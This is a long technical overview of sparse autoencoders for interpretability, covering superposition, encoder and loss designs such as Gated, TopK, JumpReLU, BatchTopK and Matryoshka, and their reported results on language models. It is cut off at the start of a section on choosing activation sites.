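# Sparse autoencoders for separating mixed meanings in the activations of language and diffusion models

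## Why neurons mix meanings and how a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers hope that each vector stands for one concept, such as French text or a red dress, so that a person can see what a model is representing at a given moment and perhaps change it. They first trained sparse autoencoders on language models in 2022 and 2023, and later applied the method to models that generate images. The literature has grown fast, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies on language processing alone.

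For each piece of input, every layer of a network computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the activation and passes it to the next layer. Some layers apply a simple non-linear function to each number separately, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The individual entries in such a layer are its neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons and features as directions

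Some neurons in a network are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one concept, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are inconvenient units for understanding a network because an observer learns very little from knowing that one is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

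One explanation begins from the idea that neurons are the wrong place to look. An activation with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and each neuron is one axis of that space. A property that the model represents, a feature, might lie along any direction, including one that runs diagonally across hundreds of axes. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If feature 1 is present with strength a₁ and has direction d₁, and so on for the others, the activation is the sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

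The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", though researchers have disputed how much that result shows. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument based on how networks compute. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to extract. The hypothesis may not hold for every feature, since some seem to occupy more than one direction. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define it as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and admit that this is slightly circular.

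### Superposition

If features are directions, a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions along these slightly overlapping directions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too.

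Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition in very small networks. They generated artificial inputs x in which each entry was one feature, equal to zero with a set probability and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, and it stored more of the features when they were absent more often. When all five were always present, it gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

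The mathematics behind this is a contest between two sums. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, while the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap, and in a purely linear network it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance. If only one feature is active, a negative overlap with another produces a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero at no cost, and a negative bias can push small positive overlaps below zero as well. Several features active at once bring the interference back. So superposition pays only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. That seems a fair description of language, in which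 few words refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music.

These results come from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the amount of superposition also depended on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a language model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts the right word in A but has to guess among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.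 Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition. This reasoning and their own failed attempts persuaded Bricken and colleagues to stop trying to build language models with neurons that each have one meaning, and instead to decompose the activations of ordinary models after training.

### The models: transformers and diffusion models

Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds to it in two steps. First, attention moves information between tokens, so a pronoun's vector can include information about the name it refers to. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a wider row of neurons, applies a non-linear function and projects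 the result back down. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

A sparse autoencoder can attach to any of these places. The residual stream holds everything the layers have accumulated so far, while the output of an attention or MLP block holds only that component's contribution. The residual stream is also the clearest example of why single coordinates make poor units of analysis, because its axes are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically. MLP neurons do have special axes, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, but they are often polysemantic too.

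Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. The network is trained on pictures with random noise added, and learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise it predicts. Each pass is called a denoising step. A typical model takes a few dozen steps, and some fast ones take between one and four. Most models work on a compressed grid of numbers instead of pixels, and a separate decoder turns the finished grid into an image.

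The denoising network is commonly a U-Net or a diffusion transformer. A U-Net shrinks the grid through a series of blocks and then expands it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. A diffusion transformer cuts the grid into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, also using a residual stream. In the U-Net and many diffusion transformers, the text prompt enters through cross-attention, which compares each image position with the prompt tokens and brings in information from those that match. Other diffusion transformers put prompt tokens and image patches into one sequence and let attention run in both directions between them. In all these designs, each activation belongs to one image position at one denoising step, so a single picture produces a new grid of activations at every step.

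### Encoder, decoder and loss

Suppose that the activations of some layer really are sparse sums of feature directions. An observer sees only the sums, and has to work out both the directions and the strengths. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two matrices and two bias vectors. Its encoder turns an activation x, with d entries, into a longer vector z with m entries:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

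Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from z:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. Many papers also call it a feature, but a latent may not match anything the model represents, so this has to be tested. The encoder computes a latent by taking the dot product of the centred activation with one row of W_enc, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. Each active latent adds its column of W_dec, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's value. The decoder directions together form the dictionary.

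Training adjusts all of this to minimise, over millions or billions of activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero on any given input. It also makes the remaining latents too weak, which is one reason later work replaced it. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the latents tiny and the directions long. Training uses no human labels.

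The dictionary is wider than the activation (m > d) because, under superposition, the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so a dictionary with only d directions could not give each feature its own. But with more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written as a sum of them in infinitely many ways. A dictionary of size 2d could even reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything, by giving each coordinate one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. The sparsity term is meant to rule out such solutions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in choosing λ: a larger λ leaves fewer latents active but loses information, while a smaller λ improves reconstruction but makes the latents harder to interpret.

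The general problem is known in mathematics as sparse dictionary learning, and stronger methods for it exist, which search for the best combination of directions separately for each input. Bricken and colleagues tried several but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also wanted to avoid finding features that the model itself cannot recover, which a more powerful algorithm might do because the exact search is computationally intractable in general. An encoder made of one linear layer and a ReLU has about the same power as the model's own MLP layers, so it should find roughly the features that those layers can.

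A low loss shows that the autoencoder has found a sparse description of the activations. It does not show that the latents are the model's true features or that people can understand them. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat these as separate questions, along with whether an explanation built on latents describes the computation the model actually performs and whether the latents are useful for some task. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

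### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows both what the encoder can do and where it breaks down. Let a layer have two neurons and three features, whose directions lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has an activation of 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when either feature 2 or feature 3 is. It is polysemantic because it responds to all three features, and an activation of −0.5 could come from either feature 2 or feature 3.

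An encoder with these three directions as its rows and all biases at zero computes the dot product of the activation with each direction, then applies the ReLU. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5.

| True strengths | Activation | Dot products | Latents after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
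| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.43) | (0.75, 0, −0.75) | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, recovery is exact because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active at full strength, each reduces the other's latent to half its true value. If one of the two is weaker, its latent can fall to zero. When all three are active at full strength, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were active.

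How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one, and the encoder gets those exactly right. If each is active half the time, the figure falls to 43%. The method therefore works only when features are sparse, and its loss also encourages sparsity.

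Part of the failure comes from the encoder rather than the geometry. In the second row, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest total of any set of non-negative strengths that produces the activation (0.5, 0.87). A search over combinations would find it, but a single pass through one linear layer and a ReLU does not. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.04 in size, against 0.5 here, so any two features should interfere less in real activations. But many features may be active at once, and their small overlaps add up.

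### From the visual cortex to language models

Researchers explained signals as sparse sums before they applied the idea to artificial networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained an algorithm to describe photographs of natural scenes with as few active elements as possible. Without any information about neurons, the algorithm learned localized, oriented patches, each tuned to a particular scale, much like the patterns that simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), by the same two researchers, examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as later work on superposition would also need to do. Early applications to language included sparse, interpretable embeddings of sentences in 2018 and a dictionary that Zeyu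 Yun and colleagues learned in 2021 from all the residual stream layers of a transformer at once.

Elhage and colleagues' toy models gave this line of work a new purpose. Three months later, in December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture described a first attempt to undo superposition with an autoencoder in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They tested the method on artificial data built from 512 known random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. The decoder directions closely matched the true ones, which slightly surprised the researchers. The method worked with dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the number of true features, provided that the L1 penalty stayed within a roughly tenfold range.

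The results were less clear on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. Dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different directions, and the three indirect signs that had pointed to the right settings on artificial data were inconclusive. One author later suspected that these autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

Two groups working independently published clearer results on language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Their autoencoder was simpler than the one above, with no decoder bias and a decoder matrix that was the transpose of the encoder matrix. A training run took under an hour on one graphics card.

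To test whether the latents were easier to understand than the alternatives, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each latent based on text that activated it. Another language model then used the description to predict the latent's activity on new text, and the latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, the latents scored higher than individual coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage was large in the model's early layers, but ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the latents had hardly any advantage in the final layer. The scores were also not high in absolute terms. For example, the first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

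Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name from earlier in the text. When they swapped in latent values from a version of the sentence with a different name, they could shift the model's answer with fewer and smaller changes than principal components required. In another test, they removed a latent that responded to apostrophes, which impaired the model's prediction of a following "s" more than any other prediction.

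But the reconstructions lost enough information that replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with them raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. The logarithmic loss rose by about 0.47, a large increase for altering a single layer. On MLP activations, many latents were dead, meaning they never became active, and sometimes the live ones no longer outnumbered the neurons. As the sparsity penalty varied, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly with no natural stopping point, which the researchers took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

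Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a much simpler model far more closely. The model was a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations, and focused on one with 4,096 latents, 168 of which were dead.

Their most careful evidence concerns a few latents that they picked because the concepts were easy to check by computer. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Among the tokens that activate it most weakly, the share drops to 25%. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron matched it, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When they trained a second transformer from a different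 random start, its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the Arabic one. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

One author scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not guess what the latent or neuron represented. This is one rater's judgement, but an automated test also favoured latents. A language model given a description of a latent could identify the output tokens that the latent promotes with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by chance.

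Replacing the real MLP activations with the reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. The largest dictionary trained, with 131,072 latents, preserved 94.5%. The researchers advised caution about these percentages, since the remainder may include many rare features and some of the latents were probably not fully monosemantic. The following year, Anthropic and OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then among their most capable models.

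## Choosing the sparsity rule and the loss

The L1 penalty in the first sparse autoencoders shrinks the values of the latents that stay active, and much of the later design work began as an attempt to prevent this. Shu and colleagues list thirteen variants of the basic autoencoder, many of which change how the encoder selects the active latents, the loss that training minimises, or both.

### Shrinkage under the L1 penalty

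Take one latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and an activation that contains only the matching feature, with strength a. If the latent has the value z, the reconstruction error is (a − z)² and the penalty is λz, so training minimises

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this expression, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 1.0 is therefore estimated as 0.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, while the correct value would give a loss of 0.40. Strengths above 0.2 are all underestimated by 0.2, and weaker ones are estimated as zero. This bias is called shrinkage, and raising λ to get fewer active latents increases it.

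One way to correct the shrinkage is to scale the latents back up after training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tried this on a one-layer language model in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze the directions of an L1-trained autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction only a little, apparently because the penalty had also led training to worse directions, which rescaling can't change.

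Their own design, the Gated autoencoder, separates two jobs that the ReLU encoder does at once. One part of the encoder determines which latents are active, and the other determines how strong they are:

z = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

Here 1[…] is 1 for each latent that meets the condition and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The rows of W_mag are rescaled copies of the rows of W_gate, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, not to the strengths. Because a step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, the reconstruction error cannot train the gate directly. The loss therefore includes a third term, which measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder can rebuild the activation from the gate's positive values.

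Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. At many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the Gated design still needed half as many active latents to preserve the same share of the model's predictive performance. Its latents were about as easy to understand as the ordinary ones. Raters who did not know which design they were looking at scored 342 latents from 0 to 2, and the Gated ones averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

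### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

A simpler way to avoid shrinkage is to drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder computes a pre-activation (a value before any cut-off) for each latent, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

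z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

The main loss for a TopK autoencoder is ‖x − x̂‖², with a small extra term to revive dead latents. The researcher chooses k directly, so there is no λ to tune. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, held the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the strengths that would give the best reconstruction. These strengths were higher on average than the encoder's own for ReLU autoencoders, but not for TopK autoencoders.

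TopK has two drawbacks. It gives every token exactly k latents, however much or little the token's activation contains, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. The dictionary also becomes tuned to the k used in training. If a user later allows slightly more latents, reconstruction still improves, but with many more it becomes substantially worse. Adding a second reconstruction term to the training loss, computed with four times as many latents, mostly fixes this but makes reconstruction slightly less accurate at the original k.

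Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, let the number of active latents vary by giving each latent its own learned threshold θ. Their activation function, JumpReLU, leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds θ and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents, written ‖z‖₀, regardless of their strength:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

In the one-latent case above, keeping the latent now adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds a². Keeping it at full strength therefore gives the lower loss whenever a exceeds √λ, which is 0.63 for λ = 0.4. A strength of 1.0 stays at 1.0, and a strength of 0.5 becomes zero, where the L1 penalty would have reduced it to 0.3.

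The difficulty is training the thresholds. On a single input, a tiny change in θ almost never changes which latents are active, so the gradient is zero and training has nothing to follow. The average loss over all inputs does change, however, because a few pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. Its derivative for latent i is

(E[2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)] − λ) p(θᵢ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction, the average E runs over inputs whose pre-activation sits exactly at the threshold, and p(θᵢ) measures how common such inputs are. The left-hand term in the bracket is the reconstruction accuracy lost by switching the latent off on those inputs, and λ is the penalty saved. If the saving is larger, training raises the threshold.

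Since almost no input sits exactly at the threshold, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the derivative from inputs within a narrow window around it. They use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the missing gradient of the jump with an artificial one that is non-zero only inside that window. Estimates are noisy if the window is very narrow and biased if it is wide. They chose a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to an average squared size of 1.

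A JumpReLU encoder can compute the same functions as a Gated encoder with shared rows, but it needs neither the Gated encoder's extra decoder pass nor the sorting that TopK requires. However, it is hard to predict how many latents a given λ will leave active, so reaching a target number usually takes several training runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a version of the penalty that targets a chosen number of active latents.

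Like TopK, BatchTopK controls sparsity directly, but it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the pre-activations of all n inputs in a training batch and keep the n × k largest. The table applies each rule to the same two sets of pre-activations.

| Rule | Kept from (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3, −0.5) | Kept from (1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 0.1, −0.2) |
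|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 |

ReLU keeps weak values, which often come from interference. TopK discards a 1.3 from the right-hand input even though it keeps a 1.2 from the left. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, the smallest of which is 1.3, leaving one latent on the left and three on the right. But it would have kept the 1.2 in a batch with smaller values, and whether a latent is active for one text should not depend on which other texts are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch after training to a single fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

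In the trained autoencoders, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. It was lowest on the marker that opens each text, whose activation contains little information. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) drops the fixed average too, using a function called sparsemax that sets the number of active latents from the pre-activations of each input.

### Head-to-head comparisons

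Most comparisons fix the number of active latents and measure the reconstruction error and how much the model's predictions get worse when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The newer rules clearly beat ReLU with an L1 penalty on both measures, and differ little from one another.

Gao and colleagues found that, in dictionaries of 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and about as well as Gated. In GPT-2 small, TopK also harmed predictions less than any alternative. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. JumpReLU beat Gated at every level of sparsity and equalled or slightly beat TopK.

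The ranking of sparsity rules can change with the model and the measure. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small at 16, 32 and 64 active latents. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three settings, but it harmed predictions less only at 16.

In the JumpReLU study, five human raters judged 405 latents from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders and gave the three designs similar ratings. TopK and JumpReLU produced more latents than Gated that are active on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. The sparsity rule may also affect whether two training runs learn the same latents when a few activations are enormous. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)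 examines this for BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

A low reconstruction error with few active latents does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent by having a direction for every possible activation.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

A milder version of this problem appears in real dictionaries as they grow. Suppose a model represents punctuation with direction p and commas with direction c, so the activation on a comma contains p + c. An autoencoder can reconstruct this with two latents, or with a single comma latent whose direction is p + c. All the rules above reward using the single latent, but the punctuation latent then fails to activate on commas. This fault is called absorption.

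Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, remove the reward by changing the loss. They choose a series of nested dictionary sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and require the first m latents to reconstruct the activation on their own for every size m in the series:

Σₘ ‖x − (W_dec[1…m] z[1…m] + b_dec)‖²

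If the punctuation latent is among the first 2,048 and the comma latent comes later, the smallest reconstruction includes p on a comma only if the punctuation latent is active. Early latents therefore tend to stay general, and later ones can specialise. The selection rule can be any of those above. The researchers used BatchTopK for Gemma 2 2B.

With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

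| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate, for latents that detect a word's first letter | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected because the nested loss prevents a shortcut that saves latents. Training also took about 50% longer with five nested sizes. But as Matryoshka dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or held steady on almost all of the researchers' measures, while other designs often got worse.

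Matryoshka's advantage is less general than these figures suggest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the absorption results concern only first letters, and that tests on board-game models, where the correct features are known, show no clear difference between Matryoshka and other designs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that classifiers limited to a single latent reached about 77% accuracy with both BatchTopK and Matryoshka. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same general latents in a second training run or in a run at a different sparsity.

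### What the squared error rewards

All of these designs still measure reconstruction quality by squared error, which gives more weight to directions in which activations are large. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied this near a network's output, where the final matrix can stretch some directions far more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error along the second.

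One experiment used artificial data built from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time. Each dictionary's score was the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones (1 is a perfect match). Undoing the stretch in the training data raised the score from 0.50 to 0.84 when the sparse structure existed before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when the structure existed only afterward. The best scaling depends on the data, and nobody knows in which coordinates a real model's features are sparse.

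Another option is to weight errors by their effect on the model. End-to-end dictionary learning, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes it, does this by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and minimising the difference between the resulting output probabilities and the original ones. A direction with little variance can then have a large effect on the loss if the model's predictions depend on it. Each training step must also run the rest of the model. Some researchers add human labels to the loss in supervised autoencoders, which they use to erase concepts from image generators.

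### The geometry behind each rule

The choice of sparsity rule affects the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and it may also affect which concepts an autoencoder can find at all. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue for this second effect in *Projecting Assumptions*. They reason that a latent can stand for exactly one concept only if the region of activation space where it is active matches the region that the concept occupies, and that the sparsity rule limits the shapes the latent's region can take.

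With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these rules suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. Some concepts may not be separable this way. For example, if a model distinguishes two properties by magnitude along the same direction, a flat boundary can pick out magnitudes above 1 but not magnitudes between 1 and 2.

With TopK, a latent is active when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which depends on how the activation's angle to that latent's encoder direction compares with its angles to the others. The region where the latent is active is a set of pyramids, which may fit some concepts that no flat boundary can isolate. But a fixed k is appropriate only if every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Earlier work suggests that truth lies along a single direction in some models, while the days of the week form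 a circle in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU can handle this difference because they can activate more latents for one concept than for another. BatchTopK should behave like JumpReLU once a fixed threshold replaces selection across the batch.

So an autoencoder that fails to find a concept does not show that the model lacks it. The argument does not establish which geometry real models use, and Hindupur and colleagues say a complete answer remains elusive. They designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, but this seems to make its reconstructions less accurate. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, below the 85% minimum the researchers set for autoencoders in their main experiments.

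### Matching pursuit for hierarchical concepts

The standard encoder may also handle hierarchies of concepts badly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) assumes that a parent concept's direction is perpendicular to those of its children, while siblings' directions may overlap. Its autoencoder, MP-SAE, replaces the single encoding pass with matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. The algorithm finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains (the residual).

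In the previous section's example of three features in two dimensions, the true strengths were (1, 0.5, 0), but a single pass through a ReLU encoder returned (0.75, 0, 0) and missed feature 2. Matching pursuit also begins by giving feature 1 a strength of 0.75. It then subtracts 0.75d₁ from the activation, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.43), and comparing this residual with the dictionary gives feature 2 a strength of 0.375. Two more steps bring the estimate to (0.94, 0.47, 0), and further steps approach the true strengths. Each step requires another comparison with the whole dictionary.

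In a test on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a two-level tree, ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders merged child concepts with their parents. Matryoshka kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations as long as the siblings did not overlap too much. On activations from four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs at the same number of active latents. Its reconstruction kept improving when it ran for more steps than in training.

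These results do not show that it is a better general-purpose choice, and the researchers do not claim that it is. The algorithm is greedy, so an early mistake can affect every later step, and its assumption may suit flat sets of concepts poorly. Bricken and colleagues' worry about encoders more powerful than the model's own layers also applies to it.

### Designs that use neighbouring text

Successive tokens in a text usually share a topic, but the standard designs encode each token separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that using BatchTopK is equivalent to assuming that latents on different tokens are independent. The paper proposes splitting each activation into a part predictable from the preceding tokens and a part that is new.

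Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, build in the assumption that meaning changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the latents for slow, high-level content. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, these must reconstruct the activation on their own, and the full set must then reconstruct it more accurately. An additional loss term compares the high-level latents z on token t with those on the token before it:

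−log [exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾))]

Here s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the preceding tokens of all the pairs in the batch, most of them from other texts. The term is small when neighbouring tokens have similar high-level latents and unrelated texts have different ones. Without the comparison to other texts, training could minimise the term by making these latents constant.

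The researchers trained these autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,000 latents and an average of 20 active. Classifiers identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much better from these latents than from BatchTopK or Matryoshka latents. They identified parts of speech equally well or only slightly worse. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a separate timescale for each latent instead of dividing latents strictly into slow and fast.

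*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encodes the average instead of single tokens. Its Mean-Chunk autoencoder reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. Cross-Chunk should favour subject matter that the chunks share, because wording peculiar to one chunk helps little in predicting its neighbour.

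The comparison used Qwen3.5-9B, 65,536 latents and the same billion training tokens for every design. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% of those from Mean-Chunk represented a stable concept beyond surface wording, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the passages in which a model backtracks in its reasoning, while BatchTopK and the temporal design detected under 5%.

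Cross-Chunk did best at matching two halves of a document that shared little vocabulary. It ranked the right passage among its top five 77.0% of the time, against 64.1% for the temporal design. This test closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, so the backtracking result is stronger evidence that longer spans help. Cross-Chunk also cannot locate a concept at a particular word, because it uses a single set of latents to describe the whole chunk.

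## Choosing activations, dictionary size and training data for a language model

Before training a sparse autoencoder, a researcher has to choose which activations to collect, what text to collect them from, how wide to make the dictionary and how many latents should be active at once. Some choices leave most latents dead or make each latent a mixture of features.

### Site and layer

The output of a single MLP or attention block is more useful than the residual stream for tracing a computation step by step, because the residual stream doesn't show what each component contributed.

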